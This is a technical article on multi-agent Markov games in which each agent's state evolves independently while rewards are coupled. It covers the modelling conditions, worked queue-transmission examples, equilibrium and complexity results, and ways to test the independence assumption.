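# Decoupled transition dynamics with coupled rewards in multi-agent systems: where the modelling assumption holds and where it breaks

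## The model: separate dynamics, shared reward

A multi-agent model has decoupled transitions and coupled rewards when each agent's state transitions depend only on its own state and actions, while each agent's payoff depends on the states and actions of all agents. Two radio transmitters on one channel fit this description if each has its own data queue and each suffers from the other's interference. Households that charge their own batteries and trade power at a common price may also fit, as may robots that move separately but work on a joint task. The model is popular because it is much easier to analyse than a general model of interacting agents. It is also easy to adopt carelessly, because its name usually covers several distinct conditions.

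### From one agent to several

The building block is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, plus either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a transmitter whose queue holds at most one data packet has the states "empty" and "full" and the actions "wait" and "transmit". The transition probabilities specify, for instance, how likely a transmission is to empty a full queue. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the queue came to be full.

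A Markov game, or stochastic game, puts several agents into one such process; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). In each state $s$, all agents act at the same time, and $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ lists their actions. The probability that state $s'$ comes next is $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and agent $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s,a)$. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) emphasises that an action changes both the rewards of the current step and the probabilities of the states the agents will face later.

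The state often divides naturally among the agents. Agent $i$ has a local state $s_i$, such as its queue, battery level or position, and the joint state is $s = (s_1,\dots,s_n)$.

A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In the general treatment of Markov games in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent's action may depend on the whole current state. A local policy uses far less: only the agent's own states, observations and past actions. The value $V_i(\pi)$ is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect when the agents follow the policies $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$. Over $H$ steps it is

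$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and some authors use the long-run average per step instead.

Agent $i$'s value depends on what the other agents do, so it makes little sense to look for its best policy in isolation. The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. Formally, the policies satisfy $V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ge V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i'$, where $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. In an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, an agent can gain at most $\epsilon$ by deviating alone.

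### The assumption as a formula

A Markov game has decoupled transitions if

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=P_1(s_1'\mid s_1,a_1)\cdot P_2(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)\cdots P_n(s_n'\mid s_n,a_n).$$

Each agent has its own transition law $P_i$, and the joint transition probability is the product of the individual ones. Each reward $r_i(s,a)$ may depend on the states and actions of all agents, who may be a team with one common reward, strict opponents, or anything in between. So one agent can raise or lower another's reward at every step, but it cannot change the other's state, such as its queue, battery or position.

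The product formula assumes that the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state do not depend on the other agents' states or actions, and that no common shock moves several agents at once. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, make both assumptions explicit by requiring that the probability of agent 1's new state stay the same when conditioned on agent 2's new state. Suppose that each of two empty queues receives a packet with probability 0.125. If the packets come from independent sources, both queues receive one with probability 0.125 × 0.125, or about 0.016. If one burst of traffic feeds both queues, both receive one with probability 0.125. Each queue's own transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but the common burst violates the formula.

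*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) allows a controlled exception. It adds an external component $s_0$ to the state for features such as weather or time, which affect the agents but which they cannot affect. The product gets an extra factor for $s_0$, and each agent's own factor may depend on $s_0$. The agents' states are then independent only given the course of $s_0$. Time is predictable, so it creates no dependence between the agents' states. Weather is random and affects every agent, so it correlates their states much as the common burst correlates the two queues.

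### A two-user transmission game

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses an example small enough to work by hand. Two users share a channel for six steps. Each user has a queue that is either empty or full, and each queue's initial state is drawn independently with equal probability. At every step each user waits or transmits, and each queue changes as follows.

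| Queue now | Action | Empty next | Full next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Wait or transmit | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Full | Wait | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Full | Transmit | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A packet arrives with probability 0.125, a transmission succeeds with probability 0.80, and a waiting packet expires with probability 0.06. Each user's reward is 0.5, plus 0.3 for transmitting a real packet, minus 0.15 for transmitting at all, minus 0.35 if both users transmit. A user who waits gets 0.50. A user who sends a packet gets 0.65 if the other user waits and 0.30 if both transmit. Transmitting from an empty queue gives 0.35 or 0 in the same two cases, so its immediate reward is always lower than that of waiting.

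In the original game, each user also gets only a noisy reading of its own queue. The reading shows the true state with probability 0.1 and is otherwise random, so it is correct 55% of the time. The arithmetic here assumes instead that each user knows its own queue exactly.

Let both queues be full, and let user 1 transmit while user 2 waits. User 1 gets 0.65 and user 2 gets 0.50. Queue 1 empties with probability 0.8, and queue 2 empties, through expiry, with probability 0.06. The formula gives the odds for the next joint state by multiplication:

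- queue 1 empty, queue 2 full: 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.752
- both full: 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.188
- both empty: 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048
- queue 1 full, queue 2 empty: 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012

If user 2 also transmits, user 1's reward drops from 0.65 to 0.30, but queue 1 still empties with probability 0.8. The assumption here is that interference lowers the users' rewards but never delays a packet. This is open to doubt, because on a real channel a collision may well keep the packet in the queue.

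Suppose the game lasts a single step. A user with a full queue gains 0.15 by transmitting if the other stays silent and loses 0.20 if the other also transmits, so transmitting is worthwhile only if the other transmits with probability below 3/7. In one equilibrium, user 1 transmits whenever its queue is full and user 2 always waits. User 2 has no reason to change, because user 1 transmits with probability 1/2, which is above 3/7. Swapping the users' roles gives a second equilibrium. In a third, each user transmits with probability 6/7 when its queue is full, and both expect exactly 0.50, no more than if neither ever transmitted. Jordan and Kamgarpour remark that the users disagree about which of them should transmit.

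### Four conditions that papers bundle together

Papers that assume decoupled transitions usually also assume that the agents' starting states are independent, that their observations are independent (each agent's observation depends only on its own local state), and that they follow local policies. Jordan and Kamgarpour include all four conditions in their definition. Together, the conditions imply that at every step the probability of a joint state is the product of the probabilities of the local states. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also relies on this property. The proof is by induction, with the independent starting states as the base case. If the local states are independent at one step, independent observations and local policies make the agents' state-action pairs independent too, and decoupled transitions then make the next local states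 independent.

Without decoupled transitions, an agent's next state depends on what the others do, so the agent no longer faces an MDP over its own local state, even when the others' policies are fixed. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two rovers pushing the same obstacle from different sides, where each rover's resulting position depends on whether the other pushes.

If the starting states are not independent, each agent's own state is evidence about the others' states from the outset. Suppose some earlier event has left both queues full or both empty, with equal probability. Each queue is still full half the time, but a user who finds its queue full now knows that the other is full too. If the other user transmits whenever its queue is full, the expected reward for sending a packet falls from 0.475 to 0.30. This effect fades if the queues' states depend less and less on where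 they started. In this example, the covariance between the two queues shrinks by about a third at every step while both users wait, so the effect matters most in short games. *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) studies long-run averages and still assumes independent starts, though under its conditions the long-run frequencies of each agent's states do not depend on where it began.

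Without independent observations, an agent senses something about the other agents, and its actions start to depend on their states. In another example from Goldman and Zilberstein, one rover turns on a flashlight, which changes what a second rover can see. Becker and colleagues rule out even leaving a marker on a rock if another rover could detect it.

The reward can leak information in the same way. A user who sends a packet and collects 0.30 instead of 0.65 knows that the other user transmitted, so the other queue is now probably empty. Altman and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players do not observe their costs, because a player could otherwise use them to estimate the other players' states and actions. The assumption is easy to overlook in practice, since a real device usually notices when its transmission has gone badly.

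Without local policies, the agents' choices make their states dependent even though each $P_i$ is unchanged. Suppose user 2 can see queue 1 and sends its own packet only when queue 1 is empty. A full queue 2 then remains full with probability 0.94 if queue 1 is full and 0.20 if queue 1 is empty. The transition formula still holds, but the joint distribution of the states is no longer a product. *Stochastic Games on a Product State Space* (Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze, 2008) studies this kind of game, in which the players observe the whole state and one another's actions. Zhang and colleagues use only local policies and call this a major limitation, because in practice agents may act on their neighbours' states.

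Judging an application therefore requires checking the formula for $P$, what each agent can see, and how it uses that information.

### Rovers, wireless users and learning agents

The assumption arose separately in at least two fields. One was planning for cooperating robots. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein showed that planning for agents with partial views of the world is extremely hard in general, even for two agents. In 2003, *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, by Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, identified a more manageable class of problems. Their example was two rovers exploring Mars that cannot communicate between sessions with ground control. Pictures of two sides of the same rock are worth more together than apart, while a second spectrometer reading of the same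 rock adds little to the first. The value of the mission therefore depends on both rovers, although neither affects the other's position or remaining resources.

The group's 2004 paper extended the model from two agents to any number and defined transition, observation and reward independence separately. If all three hold and each agent sees its own local state, the problem splits into one MDP per agent. A joint reward prevents this split.

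The other origin lies in wireless networks, where the users were rivals. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2005), in *Zero-sum constrained stochastic games with independent state processes*, analysed two players with directly opposed interests, each controlling a separate Markov chain, and applied the result to transmitters with power limits. Their 2008 paper allowed any number of players, each with its own costs and constraints. In its example, mobile terminals transmit to one base station. Each mobile's state is the condition of its radio channel, which it can influence by turning its antenna, and its signal interferes with everyone else's. The 2008 paper does not cite the work on rovers. It cites the 2005 paper and a 2003 article on zero-sum games by Gómez-Ramírez, Najim and Poznyak as earlier uses of the structure. Flesch and colleagues credit Altman's group with introducing the class.

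Recent work mostly concerns agents that must learn how to act from experience. Zhang and colleagues ask how agents with local policies can reach an equilibrium and how good that equilibrium is for the group. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022; journal version 2024) considers players who see only their own states, actions and payoffs, and who know their own transition laws. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) removes the requirement that players know these laws. Jordan and Kamgarpour add noisy sensing of the local state. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) uses the same product formula for a team with a single global reward.

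One assumption has thus acquired many names, and a search for any one of them misses most of the literature.

| Name | Source | Reward | What an agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition-independent decentralized MDP | Becker and colleagues | One for the team | Its local state and shared external features |
| Cost-coupled stochastic game with independent state processes | Altman and colleagues | Separate costs for each player | Its own past and present states and past actions |
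| Product-game | Flesch and colleagues | One per player, of any form | All players' states and past actions |
| Payoff-coupled stochastic game with independent chains | Etesami | One per player | Its own current state |
| Markov game with decoupled dynamics | Zhang and colleagues | One per agent, plus a measure of social welfare | Its own current state |
| Partially observable Markov game with decoupled dynamics | Jordan and Kamgarpour | One per player, with a restriction on how they differ | Its own noisy observations and past actions |

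The last column matters more than the name because a theorem about product-games, where everyone sees everything, does not automatically apply to users who see only their own queues.

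## What the assumption makes easier and what stays hard

When agents with decoupled transitions also start independently and follow local policies, they affect one another only through the reward. This reduces planning for one agent to a small, standard problem, but it helps much less with choosing good policies for all agents together.

### The joint distribution is a product

Let $d_{i,h}(s_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ is in local state $s_i$ at step $h$. The previous section sketched why the joint distribution is then a product:

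$$\Pr(s_h=s)=\prod_{i=1}^n d_{i,h}(s_i)\quad\text{at every step } h.$$

If this holds at step $h$, the probability of a joint state $s'$ at the next step is

$$\Pr(s_{h+1}=s')=\sum_{s,a}\;\prod_i d_{i,h}(s_i)\;\prod_i \pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s_i)\;\prod_i P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The three products come from the states at step $h$, the local policies and the decoupled transitions. Every factor belongs to a single agent, so the sum splits into $n$ separate sums:

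$$\Pr(s_{h+1}=s')=\prod_i\Big[\sum_{s_i,a_i} d_{i,h}(s_i)\,\pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s_i)\,P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\Big]=\prod_i d_{i,h+1}(s_i').$$

The same holds for actions. Agent $i$'s occupancy measure $\rho_{i,h}(s_i,a_i)=d_{i,h}(s_i)\,\pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that it visits $s_i$ and takes $a_i$ at step $h$, and the joint occupancy measure is the product of the individual ones. Hence

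$$V_i(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{s,a} r_i(s,a)\prod_{j=1}^n\rho_{j,h}(s_j,a_j).$$

The recursion in the square brackets contains only agent $i$'s own policy and transition law. If agent $i$ changes its policy while the others keep theirs, every other agent's distribution over trajectories stays the same. Most of the results below depend on this.

For long-run averages, independence alone is not enough. Etesami takes the limit of the product formula as the number of steps grows, which works if each agent's state distribution also settles down under every fixed policy. Suppose two batteries both start full and then alternate between empty and full at every step. Each is full half the time, so the product formula implies that both are full a quarter of the time, but in fact both are full half the time. Etesami's 2026 paper excludes such cycles by assuming that the effect of each agent's starting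 state fades at a fixed rate. Altman and colleagues require each player to have a single ergodic class, meaning one set of states among which the chain keeps moving for ever. Their formula for average costs is correct only if that condition also rules out such cycles.

### One agent's problem when the others' policies are fixed

Agent $i$ can now average the others out of its reward. Zhang and colleagues define the averaged reward

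$$\bar r_{i,h}(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{s_{-i},a_{-i}} r_i(s,a)\prod_{j\neq i} d_{j,h}(s_j)\,\pi_{j,h}(a_j\mid s_j),$$

which is what agent $i$ can expect at step $h$ from taking $a_i$ in $s_i$ while the others follow their policies. With this reward and its own transition law $P_i$, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP over its own local states.

The standard tool for solving an MDP is the Q-function, the expected total reward from the current step onwards for each state and action. In a Markov game it depends on the joint state and the joint action. Zhang and colleagues average it over the others' states and actions and prove that the averaged version $\bar Q$ satisfies a Bellman equation, that is, a recursion from one step to the next:

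$$\bar Q_{i,h}(s_i,a_i)=\bar r_{i,h}(s_i,a_i)+\sum_{s_i',a_i'}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,\pi_{i,h+1}(a_i'\mid s_i')\,\bar Q_{i,h+1}(s_i',a_i').$$

The recursion closes because the distribution of the other agents' states at step $h+1$ doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did at step $h$. In a general Markov game, agent $i$'s action would shift that distribution, so the average at the next step would depend on the action. To find agent $i$'s best response instead of evaluating a given policy, one replaces the average over $a_i'$ with a maximum.

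The two-user transmission game shows the method at work. Suppose that user 2 transmits whenever its queue is full, and that both users know their own queues. User 2's queue is full with probability 0.5 at the first step. At each later step the probability is 0.125 plus 0.075 times the previous one. User 1's averaged reward for sending a packet is 0.65 minus 0.35 times that probability. Working backwards from step 6 gives these values for user 1 with a full queue, if it plays optimally afterwards:

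| Step | Probability that user 2 transmits | Averaged reward for sending | $\bar Q$ of transmitting | $\bar Q$ of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 3.050 | 3.150 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.593 | 2.656 | 2.644 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 2.151 | 2.131 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.603 | 1.638 | 1.617 |
| 5 | 0.135 | 0.603 | 1.123 | 1.097 |
| 6 | 0.135 | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.500 |

User 1 should wait at the first step, when a collision is likely, and from then on transmit whenever its queue is full. The only information it needs about queue 2 is the probabilities in the second column, which its actions do not affect.

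The best response here depends on the step as well as the queue, but not on the past. Goldman and Zilberstein prove more generally that a cooperating agent loses nothing by basing its actions only on its current local state and the time, provided that transitions and observations are independent and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. The proof fails if an agent can learn about the others from another source, such as its own rewards, and Etesami's players do see their realised payoffs. Both of Etesami's papers consider only stationary policies, which depend only on the current local state, on the grounds that more general policies often take a lot of computation.

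All of this assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed. If those agents are still learning, the averaged reward changes as their policies change, even though agent $i$ cannot affect their physical states.

### Best responses as a linear program

For long-run averages, agent $i$'s best response is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are the occupancy measures $z(s_i,a_i)$, here the long-run shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. In terms of rewards rather than costs, the program of Altman and colleagues is

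$$\max_{z\ge 0}\;\sum_{s_i,a_i}\bar r_i(s_i,a_i)\,z(s_i,a_i)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a_i}z(s_i',a_i)=\sum_{s_i,a_i}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,z(s_i,a_i)\;\text{ for every } s_i',\qquad\sum_{s_i,a_i}z(s_i,a_i)=1.$$

The equation for each $s_i'$ requires the agent to enter that state as often as it leaves it. Any limit on the agent's own average costs, such as transmission power, adds one linear constraint. The solution gives the policy directly, since the agent should take $a_i$ in $s_i$ with probability $z(s_i,a_i)$ divided by the total time it spends in $s_i$.

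Transmitting from an empty queue never helps, so a user in the transmission game only chooses how to divide its steps between having an empty queue (a share $e$), waiting with a full one ($w$) and transmitting from a full one ($x$). These shares add up to 1, and flow balance requires $0.125e=0.06w+0.80x$. If the other user transmits in a share $q$ of all steps, the average reward is $0.5+(0.15-0.35q)x$. A user has a full queue 67.6% of the time if it always waits, but only 13.5% of the time if it transmits whenever it can, so neither user can usefully transmit more often than that. The coefficient of $x$ is therefore at least 0.10, and the best response is always to make $x$ as large as possible. The long-run game has one stationary equilibrium, in which both users send every packet at once and average about 0.514 per step. The single-step version in the previous section had three equilibria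 because each queue there was full with probability 1/2.

Without a power limit, there is always an optimal policy that does not randomise, but a limit may make randomising necessary. If a user may transmit in at most 5% of steps, the program sets $x=0.05$ and $w=0.426$. The queue is then full 47.6% of the time, and when it is full, the user transmits with probability 0.105.

The program is linear only because it uses occupancy measures. If $\alpha$ is the probability of transmitting from a full queue, then $x=0.125\alpha/(0.185+0.74\alpha)$, which is nonlinear in $\alpha$.

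Altman and colleagues use the program to prove that an equilibrium exists. They allow each player's constraints to depend on everyone's behaviour, and they count a deviation only if the deviating player still meets its own constraints. Under three assumptions there is an equilibrium in stationary policies:

- Each player's chain has a single ergodic class under every stationary policy.
- Each player has some policy that meets its constraints with room to spare, whatever the others do.
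- Players do not observe their costs.

The proof maps each combination of the players' policies to the set of optimal solutions to their linear programs. These solution sets are convex, and they do not jump when the other players' policies change slightly. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a combination of policies that belongs to its own solution set, which means every player is responding optimally to the rest. The second assumption prevents jumps. Without slack in the constraints, a tiny change in the other players' policies could remove a player's only good feasible policy, and the authors note that the required continuity can fail even with a single player.

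Altman and colleagues note that equilibrium strategies in general stochastic games may have to depend on the whole history of play. Here, strategies that depend only on each player's current local state are enough for an equilibrium, even when players can deviate to strategies that use their entire past.

### From a potential for each step to a potential for the game

In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function of all the policies changes by the amount that agent gains. Etesami points out that it can be hard to establish that such a function exists in a general Markov game. This is because the condition concerns total rewards over the whole run. With decoupled transitions and local policies, checking the reward at a single step is enough.

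Zhang and colleagues require a function $\phi_h(s,a)$ for each step such that, whenever one agent's own state and action change and everything else stays the same, that agent's reward changes by exactly as much as $\phi_h$. In the transmission game, such a function is

$$\phi=\sum_{i}\big(0.3\,F_iT_i-0.15\,T_i\big)-0.35\,T_1T_2,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if queue $i$ is full and $T_i$ is 1 if user $i$ transmits.

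The condition carries over to the whole game by a short argument. If $r_i-\phi_h$ does not change with agent $i$'s own state and action, it depends only on the others, so

$$r_i(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)+g_{i,h}(s_{-i},a_{-i}).$$

Let $\Phi(\pi)$ be the expected sum of $\phi_h$ over the run, and $G_i$ the expected sum of $g_{i,h}$. Then $V_i(\pi)=\Phi(\pi)+G_i$. When agent $i$ deviates, the others' states and actions keep their distribution, so $G_i$ stays the same and the change in $V_i$ equals the change in $\Phi$.

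Since $\Phi$ is linear in each agent's occupancy measures, some set of deterministic policies maximises it. These policies form an equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, the change would raise $\Phi$ above its maximum. Several learning algorithms work by increasing $\Phi$.

The step that keeps $G_i$ constant uses local policies, but in discussing the condition, Jordan and Kamgarpour assert that decoupled transitions give a potential for the whole game even when each agent's policy may depend on the joint state. The argument doesn't support this broader claim. With such policies, agent $i$'s deviation changes its own state, the others see this and react, and $G_i$ can change.

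A small example shows that no other choice of $\Phi$ would repair this. Robot 1 chooses at step 1 whether to be in room A or room B at step 2. At step 2, robot 2 may press a button. Pressing gives robot 1 a reward of 1; robot 2 always gets 0. Neither robot can affect its own reward through its own state or action, so $\phi=0$ satisfies the condition at every step. The robots' movements are decoupled as well. Now let robot 2 see where robot 1 is, and go round the following loop of policies:

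1. Robot 1 goes to A, and robot 2 presses only if it sees robot 1 in B. Robot 1 switches to B and gains 1.
2. Robot 2 switches to never pressing and gains 0.
3. Robot 1 switches back to A and gains 0.
4. Robot 2 returns to its original policy and gains 0.

The policies are now back where they started, so any function of them has changed by 0 in total. The gains add up to 1, so this game has no potential.

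The transmission game fails in the same way. In a two-step version, both queues start full and user 2 waits at the first step. User 1 chooses whether to transmit at the first step, and transmits at the second if its queue is still full. User 2 chooses between always sending its packet at the second step and sending it only if it sees that queue 1 is empty. The gains around the loop of four strategy combinations sum to 0.104 in one direction instead of 0.

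The problem does not arise in two cases. If all agents have the same reward, their common value is a potential for any kind of policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem is also unaffected, because its policies use only an agent's own recent observations and actions, and the proof in their appendix relies explicitly on each player's trajectory evolving independently. Zhang and colleagues state the result only for local policies. The practical risk is that someone checks the reward step by step, concludes that a system is a potential game, and later lets the agents see one another's states.

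### How hard the best joint policy is to find

Goldman and Zilberstein compare how hard it is to plan for a team with a shared reward. They ask whether some set of local policies achieves at least a given value within a fixed number of steps, when the agents' combined observations reveal the state but a single agent may not see all of it.

In general this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Provably, no method can solve every instance in polynomial time, which is time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. With independent transitions and observations, the problem becomes NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but good solvers often handle instances of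 useful size.

The difference arises because an agent may need to remember everything it has seen so far if agents can affect or observe one another, whereas otherwise a table with one action for each local state and step is enough. A user with two queue states, two actions and six steps can choose from $2^{12}=4{,}096$ such tables. If its action could depend on the whole sequence of queue states, it would have to plan for 126 possible sequences, which gives $2^{126}$ (about $10^{38}$) policies.

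Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, describe the same drop in complexity from NEXP to NP, which comes from the agents' independence. They add that restricting the reward alone is unlikely to reduce complexity as much.

Coordination stays hard even without any dynamics. Goldman and Zilberstein derive this hardness from the known result that a single joint decision by two agents is already NP-hard when one has two actions and the other three. Suppose two rovers earn 1 if both examine the first rock, 2 if both examine the second, and nothing otherwise. If both plan to examine the first rock, neither can increase the reward by changing only its own plan, so a search that adjusts one rover at a time stops there.

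Petrik and Zilberstein (2014), in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, put this in mathematical form. If $x$ and $y$ are the occupancy measures of two agents, the best pair of local policies solves

$$\max_{x,y}\; r_1^{\mathsf T}x+x^{\mathsf T}Ry+r_2^{\mathsf T}y,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ hold the agents' separate rewards, the matrix $R$ holds the joint reward, and $x$ and $y$ each satisfy their own flow-balance constraints. With $y$ fixed, this is a linear program in $x$, and the reverse. With both free, it is non-convex: it can have many local maxima, and solving it exactly is NP-complete. The time their algorithm needs depends mostly on the number of variables in the joint term, so two rovers with long separate missions and a few shared sites are much easier to plan for than two rovers that interact everywhere. For more than two agents, the joint term generally multiplies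 three or more sets of unknowns, and Petrik and Zilberstein doubt that their approach would scale beyond a few agents.

Some problems without fully separate rewards are also easy. Goldman and Zilberstein find a polynomial-time solution when the agents must reach one common goal and every action costs the same, for example when two rovers have to meet at their lander. Each rover only has to minimise its own expected time to the lander.

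### Equilibria with arbitrary rewards

When each agent has its own reward, the aim is an equilibrium, and decoupling the transitions does not make one easy to compute. Etesami shows that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no one knows a polynomial-time method for finding it. The hardness arises even when every player has a single local state. The transitions are then trivially independent, and the problem reduces to an ordinary one-shot game with arbitrary payoffs, for which computing a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard.

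The easier cases restrict the rewards rather than the dynamics. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value is a bilinear function of the players' occupancy measures, and a single linear program finds an equilibrium because one player maximises what the other minimises. Potential games are also easier, though they guarantee only some equilibrium, which may be a poor one.

With arbitrary rewards, agents can still learn to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents' behaviour may be correlated, and no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy instead of following the joint behaviour. Etesami's 2026 paper gives a decentralised learning method whose average play approaches this condition at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The guarantee applies to the average joint behaviour,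 not to any single set of independent policies.

### Ten agents with ten local states

Suppose ten agents each have ten local states and two actions. The joint state then has $10^{10}$ possible values.

| Quantity | Any dynamics, policies that see the joint state | Decoupled transitions, local policies |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that describe the state at one step | $10^{10}$ | 100 |
| State-action values in one agent's best-response problem, per step | $2\times10^{10}$ | 20 |
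| Transition probabilities in the model | about $10^{23}$ | 2,000 |
| Entries in one agent's reward table | about $10^{13}$ | about $10^{13}$ |

Decoupling the transitions does not simplify the reward (last row). To compute one entry of the averaged reward directly, an agent must sum over every combination of the other nine agents' states and actions, or $20^9\approx5\times10^{11}$ terms. The complexity results above count the reward table as part of the input, so for ten agents "polynomial time" can still mean polynomial in the table's roughly $10^{13}$ entries.

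Further structure and learning from experience each make the reward manageable. If a user's reward depends only on how many others transmit, computing its expected value requires only the distribution of a number between 0 and 9, which can be built up by adding the other users one at a time. An agent that learns by acting and recording its own rewards needs to estimate only 20 averages per step, because those rewards already reflect what the other agents do. The time this takes depends on how long each agent needs to visit its own ten states, not on how long the group would need to visit all $10^{10}$ joint states.

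## Checking whether the assumption holds

The assumption that transitions are decoupled is a claim about how a system works, so someone who knows the system can often refute it without data. Measurements help to find influences that this person overlooked and to judge whether known influences are weak enough to ignore.

### Four questions on paper

The assumption fails if agent 2 can change agent 1's next state when agent 1's own state and action are fixed. This happens when a collision keeps user 1's packet in its queue. Agent 2 may have this effect without doing anything, as when a robot standing still in a corridor blocks another. Describing queue 1 in more detail does not help, because the collision affects the queue within the same step. One repair is to merge the two users into a single agent whose local state contains both queues. The product form can then still hold between this pair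 and the other agents, but the two users must share what they see.

Another repair gives up the product form only in the joint states where the robots influence each other's transitions. Spaan and Melo (2008), in *Interaction-Driven Markov Games for Decentralized Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty*, give each robot its own MDP and list these interaction states. A joint transition law applies in the listed states, and the product formula applies everywhere else. In their example, two robots must pass through the same doorway, and the list contains only the joint states with both robots near it. The model assumes that the robots can communicate without limit or noise in these states. After two robots have passed through an interaction state, their positions may be correlated, so the results of the previous section no longer hold exactly, even far from the doorway.

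If the agents' states respond to a common shock, such as the burst of traffic that fills both queues, the modeller can add a common state $s_0$, as Becker and colleagues do, provided that no agent influences it and every agent observes it. In *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2021), each agent's policy accordingly uses both the common state and the agent's own state. If the users cannot observe the burst, a user who has just received a packet has reason to think that the other has one too. The modeller must then give up the product form or find a way to show the agents the shock.

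The product formula assumes that every combination of individual actions is possible, so one check is whether agent 2's choice ever rules out an action of agent 1. For example, a base station may grant each time slot to only one user. If the model includes a rule for who goes first, whether user 1's packet is sent depends on user 2's request, and the transitions are coupled. Fixed shares of the slots, agreed in advance, keep the transitions decoupled but waste capacity whenever a user has nothing to send. If a combination is possible but harmful, the penalty for it belongs in the reward. A limit on long-run averages, as in the work of Altman and colleagues, does not affect the transitions.

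One check is whether agent 1's local state omits something that agent 2 influences. Suppose both users send to a receiver that rejects packets when its buffer is full. User 2's transmission doesn't affect queue 1 in the current step, but it fills the buffer, which makes user 1's next packet more likely to fail. Testing one step at a time would miss this effect.

Adding the missing variable to agent 1's local state restores the product form only if no other agent influences that variable. This works for a transmitter's temperature, which depends on its own recent use. It does not work for the buffer level, because agent 2 would then change agent 1's state directly.

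Agent 1 can still plan alone in such a case if the other agents' policies are fixed. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) prove in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* that a local model can be exact if its state includes suitable parts of the agent's own history. In their example, two robots search a house for a target. They move independently, but either can set a flag, "target found", that both see. The longer robot 1 has searched its own rooms without finding the target, the more likely the target is to be in robot 2's rooms, so robot 1's history helps it predict when the flag will change. Robot 1's local model must be rebuilt whenever robot 2's policy changes.

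### Estimating the influence from data

The data test compares one agent's transitions under different behaviour of the others. For each local state $s_i$ and action $a_i$, one sorts the recorded steps by a condition $c$, meaning the other agents' states and actions at that step. The estimated transition law under each condition is a ratio of counts:

$$\hat P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i;c)=\frac{N(s_i,a_i,c,s_i')}{N(s_i,a_i,c)}.$$

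The total variation distance between two conditions $c$ and $c'$ is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{s_i'}\big|\hat P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i;c)-\hat P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i;c')\big|.$$

The dependence level is the largest such distance between the true distributions, over all agents, local states, actions and pairs of conditions. For a queue that is either empty or full, the distance is the difference between two probabilities. If a packet leaves the queue with probability 0.80 when the other user is silent and 0.75 when it also transmits, the distance is 0.05.

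If the other agents' actions are not logged, one can switch their behaviour instead, for example by silencing user 2 in some blocks of time and letting it transmit constantly in others. The blocks should be short and in random order, so that slow changes such as weather are not mistaken for an effect of user 2's behaviour.

Noise alone produces a positive estimated distance. If the true success rate is 0.80 under both conditions and each has 100 observations, the estimated rates still differ by about 0.045 on average, and the largest of many such distances will be larger. To see how much of an estimate is noise, one can shuffle the condition labels among steps with the same $s_i$ and $a_i$, recompute the distance, and repeat many times. If the influence is real, the original distance should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones.

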